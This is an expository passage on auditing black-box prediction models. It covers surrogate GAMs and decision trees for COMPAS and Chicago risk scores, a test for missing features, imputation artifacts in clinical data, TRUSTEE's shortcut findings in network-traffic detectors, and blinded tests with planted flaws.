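The New York formula gives 3 points if officers stopped someone over a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues used it to score 126,457 records from 2012, each with 40 features. The surrogate recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature 0. This was an easy test because the formula is a plain sum and the surrogate had all of the formula's inputs.

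The Chicago score is a better test because its formula was not available. The police released 16 features and said that the score uses only eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all 16. It produced clear curves for the eight features in use and assigned no importance to the other eight, which include race and sex.

The outcome model used those eight features, so they carry information about who becomes involved in a shooting. A lack of information therefore does not explain why the surrogate ignored them. The surrogate separated the two groups of features even though it reproduced the Chicago score noticeably less well than a random forest did. The check depends on the police's own account of their model.

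### Where COMPAS departs from recorded reoffending

The two COMPAS curves nearly coincide for the number of prior offences. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the surrogate is faithful to COMPAS and that differences on other features are meaningful. The curves also agree for ages 20 to 70, but at 18 and 19 the surrogate predicts low risk while the outcome model predicts the highest risk. The surrogate also assigns more risk to Black defendants and to women than the outcomes support, and less to white defendants and to men. The outcomes may also be biased, because past discrimination affects whose offences are recorded.

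Each of these differences has several possible causes. Only 3% of people in the data are between 18 and 20, and only 19% are women, so the curves are less certain for these groups. COMPAS may also be too simple. When Tan and colleagues added pairwise terms, they found strong interactions of very young age with sex, charge seriousness and length of stay. A score that can't express those interactions might have to lower the predicted risk for all very young defendants. COMPAS could also depend on information that ProPublica's file lacks.

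### The missing-feature test

Suppose the black box uses a feature *z* that is absent from the audit data and also affects the outcome. When someone's *z* is unusually high, their score is higher than the surrogate predicts, and their outcome is worse than the outcome model predicts. The two models' errors should therefore be positively correlated.

To see how large the correlation could be, let *z* have variance 1 and be independent of the features *x* in the table, and let

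score = *f*(*x*) + *bz*

outcome = *g*(*x*) + 0.5*z* + *e*

where *b* is positive and *e* is independent noise with variance 1. With enough records and a suitable model class, the surrogate learns *f* and the outcome model learns *g*. The errors left over are *bz* and 0.5*z* + *e*. Their covariance is 0.5*b*, and their standard deviations are *b* and √(0.25 + 1) = 1.118, so

correlation = 0.5*b* / (1.118*b*) = 0.45

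The weight *b* cancels, so the correlation does not measure how heavily the black box relies on *z*. In practice the surrogate also makes other errors. If these are unrelated to *z* and have the same variance as *bz*, the correlation drops to 0.32.

The example uses signed errors, but the paper uses the norm of each error, which keeps its size and drops its sign. This weakens the signal. If *z* and *e* are Gaussian, a correlation of 0.45 between signed errors becomes 0.18 between their sizes. But the unsigned version can detect a black box that uses *z* in the wrong direction, where the signed correlation would be −0.45.

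Unsigned errors can also correlate when no missing feature predicts the outcome. Suppose half the people have a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk, and the outcome model predicts these risks correctly. The surrogate misses the score by 1 point for people in the low-risk half and by 2 points for the rest, too high or too low at random. The outcome model's errors average 0.18 in size for the low-risk half and are always 0.5 for the others. The signed errors are uncorrelated, but their sizes have a correlation of 0.69 because the same people are harder for both models to predict. It would be sensible to calculate both the signed and unsigned correlations.

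For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, and two rank-based measures gave similar results. For the other three scores, no interval extended above 0.03. The New York result is weak evidence because that surrogate reproduced the formula and had almost no error left to correlate. Tan and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's data probably lack at least one key feature of COMPAS.

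They also point out that no surrogate's typical error was much below 2 on the 10-point scale. This may be stronger evidence of missing information than the correlation is, because if COMPAS always gives the same score for the same answers, a flexible model with the right inputs and enough records should come much closer. The correlation also suggests that the missing information predicts reoffending, but a correlation of sizes is only weak evidence for that.

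### What the test misses or mistakes

If *z* has no effect on the outcome, the 0.5 in the example becomes 0 and the signed correlation disappears, however large *b* is. For instance, a lender's score might depend on an applicant's brand of phone even though the brand does not predict default. An auditor would particularly want to find such a feature, but the only sign of it would be the surrogate's poor fit.

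The test also fails when the other inputs predict *z*. If they account for 90% of its variance, both models reconstruct most of *z* from them, and the correlation drops to 0.16 for signed errors and 0.02 for their sizes. The near-zero results for the Chicago and Lending Club scores therefore can't rule out a feature of this kind. The surrogate would fit well, but its curves would show the effect of *z* as an effect of the features that predict it.

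A correlation can also arise when no feature is missing, if the two models share a fault. For example, if the score and the outcome both depend on the product of two features in the table, two plain GAMs will both fail to capture it. With this product in place of *z*, the calculation again gives 0.45. Random forests can represent such products. On COMPAS, the forest fitted no better than the GAM, so a missed interaction is an unlikely explanation. On the Chicago score, the forest did fit better, but the errors of the two GAMs hardly correlated, presumably because the outcomes do not depend on the same interactions as the score. An auditor can also run the whole test with random forests, because it does not require readable models.

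A wrongly recorded feature has the same effect as a missing one. If COMPAS used a defendant's true number of arrests but the auditor's file contains a wrong number, both the score and the outcome can differ from predictions based on the file, and in the same direction.

### Later analyses of COMPAS

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) used the vendor's documentation to identify what the auditors were missing. COMPAS has separate scores for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. Each combines the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several groups of questionnaire items. Even after adding probation records from the county clerk, the researchers could compute only some of the items.

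| Group of items | Items available | Score that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | general |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | violent |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | general |

For the general score, auditors had both ages but only 4 of the other 26 items. The test correctly indicated that inputs were missing, but fewer were missing than some accounts suggested. Researchers often described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, the number of items on its questionnaire. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

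Rudin and colleagues think a GAM probably has the right form for COMPAS, but they reject the curves that Tan and colleagues obtained. If age is correlated with the missing survey answers, the surrogate will use age to compensate for them, and its age curve will be wrong. This objection is fair, and the effect it describes could explain the surrogate's low risk at ages 18 and 19.

Their own method avoids the problem by looking only at the lowest scores. According to the documentation, age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score. People with no criminal history and the least risky answers should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows age's contribution, regardless of how much the missing items add to other people's scores.

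The slope of that edge changes with age, whereas the documentation gives a straight line. The raw general score falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The estimate is based on 100 people, and Rudin and colleagues could not check the crucial assumption for the two groups of items for which they had no data.

They then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, but even flexible models did so poorly. Adding race reduced a random forest's error only from 0.533 to 0.524, so they suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. The race curve in the surrogate could therefore reflect missing answers about work and education, which they expect to be highly correlated with race.

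*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) discusses the owner's reply. The company called the published formula an informal description and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers take this to mean that age may indeed enter nonlinearly. They had also removed age from the inputs and found that the remainder was no harder to predict. The company objected that age at first arrest was still among the inputs and could have stood in for age. The researchers answered that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest alone, but conceded that it might matter in combination with criminal history.

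The reply also revealed that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they recounted using arrests, the lower edge of the remaining score, plotted against criminal history, became clearer. Counting charges may therefore explain part of why criminal history had seemed only weakly related to the score.

The direction of an error can help distinguish missing features from wrongly recorded ones. Under the documented rules, the answers missing from the auditor's data can only raise a score. They could explain why COMPAS rates someone as riskier than those data suggest, but not why several people with long criminal records received very low scores. Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone entered those records incorrectly or left them out. An auditor can use this argument only with some knowledge of how the missing features affect the score.

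Errors in the outcome data can also cause differences between a surrogate and an outcome model. *Distill-and-Compare* took its outcomes from ProPublica, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a data-processing mistake in ProPublica's files that other researchers had not identified.

Some checks need outcomes but no surrogate, so missing inputs do not affect them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether a model predicts a trait it should not track, such as being under 25, better than it predicts reoffending. The researchers trained their own logistic regression on the COMPAS data and found no evidence of this, with a p-value close to 1. This result does not apply to the COMPAS score itself.

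### When the black box never had the feature

The missing-feature test can't detect a feature that the black box also lacked, because that feature had no separate effect on the scores. Its absence can reduce accuracy and even reverse the apparent effect of a feature that the black box does have.

The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes how a program for learning readable rules found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

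A made-up example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose 20% of asthmatics and 12% of other patients die without intensive care, and that intensive care cuts both figures by three-quarters, to 5% and 3%. If 90% of asthmatics but only 10% of the others receive it, the overall death rates are

asthma: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

no asthma: 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.1%

Asthma raises patients' risk at each level of care, but it appears to lower their risk when the data omit the level of care. A hospital that used a model built from these figures to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the treatment that made them appear low-risk.

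In the original project, neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team chose not to use them on patients. The team could have corrected the asthma effect, but it could not see what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at lower risk.

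Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with pairwise terms to 14,199 patients from the project. None of the 46 features recorded the intensity of treatment, and asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also receive earlier and more aggressive care. The model had the highest AUROC (0.857) of the five kinds they compared, so its accuracy did not indicate a problem.

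*Distill-and-Compare* would not have given one either. A surrogate for a neural network trained on these patients would show asthma as protective, and so would an outcome model fitted to the same patients, so the difference between the two curves would be close to zero.

### Traces of wrong codes and filled-in values

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports another problem in the same pneumonia data, which previous users had overlooked. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients and was recorded as zero. The data contained no heart rates between 38 and 125, apparently because staff had assumed that these patients were normal. In that range the GAM's curve was a flat line between the high risks on either side, and it added 0.22 to the log-odds of death. At zero, where the healthy patients were, it subtracted 0.04. If a hospital started to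 enter normal heart rates, the predicted odds of death for those patients would rise by about 30% for no medical reason.

Filling in missing values with an average produces a different pattern. In an intensive-care dataset, 60% of patients had no value for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. A low ratio indicates poor lung function, and a value around 1,000 is healthy. Doctors often skip the measurement when a quick fingertip test looks good, so most patients without a value had healthy lungs. Someone had filled in the missing values with the average of the recorded ones, 323.6. The GAM's risk curve drops sharply at exactly that value and is higher on both sides.

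This hardly affects test accuracy, because the low prediction is right for the 60% of patients with a filled-in value. But it is wrong for the few patients whose ratio really is near 323 and whose lungs are not healthy. Chen and colleagues point out that redrawing the curve can't fix this, since the same point represents two very different groups. They suggest giving missing values their own code.

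They also automated the search for such spikes. Filling gaps with the average leaves the average unchanged, so the program can find the filled-in value by averaging the data. It measures how sharply each feature's curve bends at each point, and flags the feature if the bend at the average is among the most extreme 5% or so. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous features, including heart rate, whose curve had a spike too small to notice by eye.

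More advanced methods of filling in missing values can do harm that is harder to see. Chen and colleagues tried MissForest, which predicts missing values with random forests, and a method that averages the most similar patients. Both filled in missing P/F ratios with values well below 1,000, although most patients missing the ratio were probably healthy. This lowered the predicted risk of truly sick patients across ratios from 0 to 800, without an obvious spike at one value. For urea, a waste product in the blood, both methods also produced many small spikes.

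These examples are all outcome models, but a surrogate can show similar traces if the auditor's table contains the same zeros and averages that the black box received. Tree-based curves work better here than splines, which can flatten a narrow spike.

If the vendor filled the gaps but the auditor's table still has blanks, the auditor can give the blanks an impossible value, such as −5 for bilirubin. Chen and colleagues do this to test whether values are missing at random. If they are, patients with blanks should be typical, and the curve at −5 should be near zero. The bilirubin curve was not near zero there. In simulations, the test raised a false alarm in at most 8% of datasets with random gaps and detected about 90% of non-random gaps. In a surrogate, the curve at −5 would show how the black box treats patients without a measurement. If the curve were as high there as at the average bilirubin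 level, that would suggest the vendor had filled in the average.

Another option is to add terms that indicate whether each value is missing, but this can make the model too large to read. To prevent this, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024) limit the number of terms directly in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*. They report that their models are much smaller than those from earlier methods and similarly accurate or more accurate.

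A wrong code that looks like a real value is harder to find. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3, for a patient who is completely unresponsive, to 15. Staff can't score a heavily sedated patient properly and should record that. But according to *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024), they sometimes enter 3 or 15 instead, and habits may differ between intensive care units. If many sedated patients with a 3 are healthier than patients in a true coma, the risk curve would be too low at 3. An auditor might see this by fitting separate surrogates for units with different habits, but only if the black box was also trained separately on those units. A single black box applies the same curve to every 3, so the auditor would learn more by fitting separate models to the actual outcomes in those units.

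### Deciding whether an odd shape is an error

A surrogate's curve describes what the black box does, so an auditor needs something to compare it with to judge whether it is wrong. An outcome model can serve as that comparison when its data do not share the fault. The low COMPAS risk at ages 18 and 19 would not look obviously wrong to someone who knew nothing about crime, but the outcome model shows that it does not match the records. If a vendor filled in missing values with averages before training and the auditor has the original measurements, the surrogate may show a dip that the outcome model does not.

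When both models share the odd shape, as with asthma, the auditor needs information from outside the data to explain it. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the pneumonia project, describes how the team took the asthma rule to the doctors at its next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor and suggested that faster treatment explained the pattern. Explaining the P/F ratio pattern required knowing about the fingertip test.

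Patterns in missing data can supply some of this knowledge. Chen and colleagues fitted GAMs that predict whether a value is missing. Sodium was usually missing when bilirubin was, because the blood panel that includes bilirubin also includes sodium. Urea was more often missing when a patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors order fewer blood tests for patients who seem well.

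Even experts cannot explain every shape. In the pneumonia GAM, the risk jumps slightly at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed patients' activity, insurance or willingness to seek care. For the jump at 86, they wonder whether staff treat patients over 85 differently, or whether the model has fitted noise. Refitting the model on another sample would help to rule out noise, but a jump caused by different treatment would reappear in any sample where staff also treated patients over 85 that way.

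A surprising shape can also be correct. For example, the link between high platelet counts and sepsis in the Mannheim data seems to be real. For asthma, the most direct evidence would come from patients whose care did not depend on their history of asthma, but Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising treatment to collect such data is usually unethical.

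## Decision-tree surrogates for invalid features and shortcuts

A plain GAM gives each feature one curve for all cases, but a black box may use a feature only for some cases, such as patients over 50. A decision tree can represent this directly. It sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, then gives the same prediction to all cases that reach the same end point, or leaf. The first question is the root, and the questions and leaves are together called nodes.

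### How a surrogate tree grows

The software starts with all the records in one group and tries splitting it on every feature and threshold. It keeps the split that best separates the black box's outputs, then repeats this within each new group. For class labels, it usually measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity, the probability that two randomly chosen records have different labels. *ShapShift* (2026), which uses surrogate trees to explain why a model's predictions shift, writes this as a count of the pairs in a group on which the black box's outputs differ.

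Suppose a black box predicts that cancer will return in 40% of patients. The Gini impurity of its predictions is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. A split on tumour size might divide the patients into equal halves, with predicted recurrence in 60% of one and 20% of the other. The halves have impurities of 0.48 and 0.32, which average 0.40, so the split gains 0.08. If another feature separates the two predictions perfectly, splitting on it gains the full 0.48, and it becomes the root.

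The root split applies to every record, while lower splits apply only to the records that reach them. The root feature is therefore the single feature that best separates the black box's outputs across the whole dataset. That makes it a good lead for an auditor, but the black box might use a different feature that is correlated with it.

The method greedily picks the best split available at each step and never revises it. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that practical algorithms are therefore usually approximate, although several exact ones have appeared in recent years.

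### Sampling new inputs for each branch

Each split in a decision tree leaves less data for choosing the next one. If each split halves 404 patients, a group four levels down has only about 25, and the next split can easily be due to chance. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) avoid this problem in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* by generating new inputs.

1. Fit a probability distribution to the training inputs. They use a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted blend of bell-shaped clusters in which the features vary independently within each cluster.
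2. Start with a single leaf.
3. For a leaf that might be split, list the conditions on the path to it, such as "age over 50 and high cholesterol", and sample *n* new inputs that satisfy all of them.
4. Query the black box on these inputs.
5. Estimate the gain of each possible split from the answers.
6. Split the leaf with the highest gain, and repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size or no split has any gain.

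Let *C* stand for the conditions on the path to a leaf and *f* for the black box. The weighted impurity is

*H*(*C*) = Pr(*C*) × (1 − Σ Pr(*f*(*x*) = *y* | *C*)²)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs *y*. The gain from splitting feature *x*ᵢ at threshold *t* is

*H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* and *x*ᵢ ≤ *t*) − *H*(*C* and *x*ᵢ > *t*)

The factor Pr(*C*) gives little weight to rare cases. A split that perfectly sorts an evenly mixed group containing 2% of the inputs gains only 0.01, less than the mediocre split on tumour size.

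Because features are independent within each cluster, the third step takes little computation. The program picks a cluster according to how likely it is to produce inputs that meet the path's conditions, then samples each feature from a Gaussian cut off at the path's limits. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards inputs that fail the conditions, so few remain for nodes deep in the tree.

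The extra data improved fidelity. On breast-cancer data, the new method's trees reached an F1 score of 0.957 against the predictions of the random forest they copied, compared with 0.945 for CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm. The new method also beat CART in every other comparison. But the auditor must be able to query the black box freely, so the method would not work on ProPublica's file of COMPAS scores.

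### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree, which the same procedure would grow with unlimited samples. For any *ε* and *δ* above zero, with a large enough sample, the two trees agree on at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of inputs with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The proof assumes that the input distribution has a continuous, bounded density over a limited range, and that no two candidate splits tie for best.

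The theorem doesn't say that the tree converges to the black box. A seven-node tree asks at most three questions, and more samples will not help it copy a model that depends on 40 features. Nor is the limit necessarily the best tree of its size. Consider again the alarm that sounds when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, each present in half the cases. Splitting on either condition alone leaves the alarm sounding in half of each group, so the gain is zero and the algorithm stops at a single leaf. That leaf matches the alarm only half the time, although a tree with three questions would match it exactly. (All the possible first splits tie here, so the theorem's assumptions fail as well.)

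Convergence is also relative to the fitted distribution. If the mixture misses a correlation between features, the algorithm will query the black box on patients who could not exist and may choose splits that matter only for them. Bastani and colleagues list better input distributions as future work.

To check how quickly the trees stabilize as the number of samples (*n*) grows, they extracted ten trees in separate runs from a random forest for diabetes risk and compared the nodes at matching positions. With *n* = 2,000, an average of 52% of nodes had the same feature and threshold. With *n* = 20,000, this rose to 67%, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

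### A forest trained with an invalid feature

In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same researchers tested whether a tree can expose an invalid feature. They trained a random forest on a breast-cancer dataset to predict whether the cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately left the time to recurrence among its inputs. That feature is invalid because it determines the label and can't be known when the prediction is made.

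They then extracted a seven-node tree for each of ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was the root of six. If each tree used three of the 32 features at random, any given feature would appear in about 9% of the trees, so chance does not explain why the invalid feature appeared in all ten.

It is less clear why the feature was not always at the root, since a single threshold on it should almost determine the label. This may be partly because random forests usually consider only a random subset of features at each split, which spreads their reliance over several inputs. An auditor who extracted one tree and looked only at its root could have missed the fault.

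The tree also doesn't show whether the feature is valid. A strong legitimate predictor would appear in the same place, so the analyst has to know what the feature means and when its value becomes available.

Comparing trees from several models can help when nobody knows which feature to suspect. On a wine-origin dataset, five of ten neural networks did well and the other five did poorly. Bastani and colleagues found the feature "chlorides" near the top of trees from the poor networks but in none of the trees from the good ones.

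### A weak dependence that some trees omit

The same paper examines random forests that predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, with gender among the inputs. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, at the fourth or fifth level, below past failures and grades in other classes.

For the forests whose surrogate trees included gender, the average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points. For the other three forests, the difference was 0.11 to 0.32 points. A forest can therefore use gender even when its surrogate tree omits it. The two ranges overlap slightly, so whether gender appears in a tree depends partly on the tree's size and on chance.

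These figures compare groups, so unlike an intervention on gender alone, they may include differences in other inputs that are correlated with gender.

High fidelity would not rule out such an effect. A gap of 0.5 points between two equal halves of the students adds 0.0625 to the variance of the predictions. The 31-node trees extracted from these forests had a mean squared error of 0.40 against the forests' predictions, more than six times that amount.

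Where gender appeared, its position in the tree showed which students it affected. Between 18% and 39% of students reached the gender split, and in five of the seven trees they were students with low grades (below 8.5) in another class.

### TRUSTEE

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents TRUSTEE, a tool that looks for shortcuts in models that classify internet traffic. TRUSTEE resamples existing records instead of inventing new ones, so a fixed table of scored records should be enough to build the surrogate tree.

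1. Take a random sample of the records, by default 30%, and divide it into training and test parts.
2. Grow an unrestricted tree on the training part to match the black box's outputs.
3. Find the test records on which the tree and black box disagree, and add extra copies of them to the pool so that later trees are more likely to see them.
4. Repeat this 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
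5. Prune it to the *k* branches that classify the most records.
6. Repeat the whole process ten times and output the tree whose predictions agree most often with those of the other nine.

TRUSTEE measures fidelity by F1 score for classes and *R*² for continuous outputs, and size by the number of nodes. The user sets *k* according to how much a person is willing to read. Pruning matters because unrestricted trees can be very large. The tree for one attack detector had 899 nodes, but its top three branches fit in a small diagram.

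### Confirming the shortcut in a VPN detector

One model they examined was a published neural network that distinguishes virtual private network (VPN) traffic, which is sent through an encrypted tunnel, from ordinary traffic. Its inputs are the first 784 bytes of each session, and its creators reported precision and recall of 99.9% or higher. TRUSTEE produced a tree with three questions, about bytes 43, 47 and 49, that matched every decision the network made on the test data.

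None of those bytes carries information about encryption. The ordinary recordings all began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, which shifted the bytes after it to different positions. Byte 49 gave the protocol number, 6 or 17, in most VPN recordings, but in the ordinary ones it was part of a machine's hardware address and usually above 17.

Jacobs and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary ones and running the network again. If the tree was correct, changing the three bytes should have made the network misclassify every VPN recording.

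| Bytes changed | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect on the network. The tree had perfect fidelity on the test data but wrongly predicted how the network would respond to this change, because the misaligned headers contained many equivalent clues. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to the headers, and changing the first 128 bytes reduced the network's performance to roughly chance.

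The last test is not quite conclusive by itself. Randomizing 128 bytes creates inputs unlike any in the training data, which might cause errors even in a network that had learned something from the encrypted content. Retraining the network on recordings with matching headers would show whether the content is informative.

However, realigning the headers might not fix the dataset. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) analysed the same recordings and found that transport-layer identifiers, such as port numbers, substantially distinguish the classes on their own, although how well depends heavily on the application. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) argues that the choice of model and explanation tool limits the diagnosis of shortcuts through a trained classifier, and proposes searching the traffic data directly. An auditor who has the training data should also do this, but the search shows which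 shortcuts are available, not which ones a particular model uses.

### Confirming the shortcut in a Heartbleed detector

Another case concerned Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak its memory in an oversized reply. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on a widely used dataset with 13 kinds of attack. It detected Heartbleed with an F1 score of 1, although the test set contained only three Heartbleed examples. The extracted tree separated every Heartbleed record from the rest of the data at its root, using the size of the largest packet in the server's replies.

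With that feature removed, the total time between the server's packets separated the attack almost as well. The original recordings showed that the attacker had never closed the connection between messages, which made these values unusually high.

The researchers then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection after the server leaked data. The forest detected none of them, and its F1 score fell to 0.

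Replies in the new attacks were about the same size as in the old ones, so the tree's root rule would still have flagged them. The forest must have required something else, probably the long connection time. As with the VPN detector, the tree correctly suggested that the model relied on a quirk of the data but did not describe the model's actual rule.

Jacobs and colleagues found that the surrogate tree for another attack detector relied on a packet field whose values reflected where and on what operating system the attacks originated. After they removed this field and most other prominent ones, the retrained model still had an F1 score of 0.990. This shows that the dataset contained many shortcuts, but it doesn't reveal which one the original model used, because retraining creates a new model. On traffic from a campus network, the original model's average F1 score was 0.282.

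In the January 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report that they have now examined nine published networking models and found none credible. They trace every fault to the training data. The editorial is not peer-reviewed, and its authors include the developers of TRUSTEE. The team chose the models through an informal survey, so the result does not show how common such faults are.

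### Later uses and an independent test

Fu (2026), in *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, applied TRUSTEE to a neural network that detects attacks on a car's internal network. The pruned tree asks one question, whether two messages with the same identifier arrived on the same interface within 3.41 milliseconds of each other. This alone matched 96.1% of the network's decisions on 10,000 test windows. (A tree that always answered "no attack" would have matched 89.0%.)

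The network flagged 141 windows in recordings of one type of attack, which abuses the protocol that garages use for diagnostics. The pruned tree missed all of them, while the full tree, with 95 nodes, missed only one. The full tree found the rest by checking whether any message came from an interface called can9. Of the 147 windows that reached the resulting leaf, 140 were attacks of this type. Fu considers this a potential shortcut, since the interface may be where someone happened to record the attacks. Despite its high fidelity, the pruned tree would not have alerted an auditor to this possibility. An auditor who had seen the full tree could test it by changing the interface label in those windows and querying the network again.

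TRUSTEE has also failed on some models. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) tested it on four detectors with recordings of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. The table gives the *R*² of the full trees and the average share of top features that two runs had in common.

| Detector | Fidelity (*R*²) of full tree | Overlap of top features between runs |
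|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.833 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.033 |
| HELAD | 0.0 | 0.200 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 1.000 |

For HorusEye, TRUSTEE selected the same features in every run, but the tree fitted worse than a constant, so consistent features are not evidence that a surrogate is faithful. For ENIDrift, the tree fitted fairly well, but the features changed almost completely between runs.

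Jacobs and colleagues had also analysed Kitsune on the Mirai recordings and found much higher fidelity, 0.99 for the full tree and 0.94 for the version with three branches. In the later test, the full tree needed 133,377 nodes to reach 0.786, and the version with three branches reached 0.697. One possible reason is that Jacobs and colleagues used a subset balanced between normal and attack traffic, which would suggest that the choice of audit data can matter as much as the choice of tool.

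### Trees compared with additive models

The diabetes forest shows what a tree can add to a GAM. Bastani and colleagues found that the forest's surrogate tree classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical link but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data fit this explanation, since patients in the group who had no previous visits were at higher risk than those with one.

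Abdominal pain, one of these diagnoses, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk among all patients and −0.098 in this group. A plain GAM has only one term for abdominal pain, so it would largely average the effect away. A pairwise term would not fully capture it either, because it depends on age and cholesterol together. (The forest itself predicted diabetes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so the tree is evidence about the forest and not about the disease.)

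Trees also represent thresholds well, such as those of the liver score. They are much less efficient when a feature has a small effect on everyone. A GAM can represent a constant difference between male and female students with one term. A tree with 16 leaves would have to split every leaf by gender, and other splits would improve the fit more. A small tree can therefore omit a feature that affects every case.

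When two features are so correlated that they nearly duplicate each other, a tree often includes only one, because after it splits on one, the other adds almost nothing in that branch. Small changes in the records can decide which one the tree includes. TRUSTEE's final step doesn't prevent this, because it compares the trees' predictions and not their features. A GAM may instead divide the effect between the two features.

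An auditor should therefore extract many trees from resampled data and count how often each feature appears, treating closely correlated features as one group. If the black box accepts queries, the auditor should then change all the features in a suspicious group together. Changing only the three bytes in the VPN detector's tree would have led to the wrong conclusion that the detector did not rely on the headers.

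## How reliably audits by query find planted flaws

The experiments so far show that a surrogate can expose a flaw, but not how often it misses one. Nobody knows every flaw in a commercial model, so an audit that finds nothing might mean that the model is sound or that the method failed. To measure reliability, researchers build models with known flaws and mix them with models that have none. They count how many of the flaws an auditor finds and how many it reports that don't exist.

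### Early tests with image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and correctly classified 97% of background pictures that contained no animal. They then applied methods that score how much each part of a picture contributes to the output, including the local surrogate LIME. The resulting heat maps emphasised the background.

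The same methods failed to detect wrong training labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same whether the network had learned from the right label or the wrong one. Success in finding one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence that a method will find another.

Fifty-four people used three types of heat map to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for sale, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median ratings for the three types were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, which some participants still recommended. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they saw wrong predictions, which a model that relies on a shortcut often does not make.

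In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested users who did not know which shortcut to look for. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested a shortcut in models that did not use one, so a fair test needs to include sound models too.

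*FIND* (2023) applied the idea to automated auditors. It provides functions with a known structure for an auditor to query and then describe. It concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to do this robustly by themselves.

### A blinded test on stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a much newer auditor on models trained with real patient data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained a logistic regression, a GAM with pairwise terms, boosted decision trees and a neural network to predict death within six months, and another four models to predict death or dependency. The inputs were 25 clinical variables recorded at enrolment. On patients who joined the trial later, the eight models had AUROCs between 0.789 and 0.794.

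Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model by changing its log-odds:

- In the first copy, they subtracted 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women with hemianopia (loss of half the visual field). These subgroups contained 6% to 13% of the training patients.
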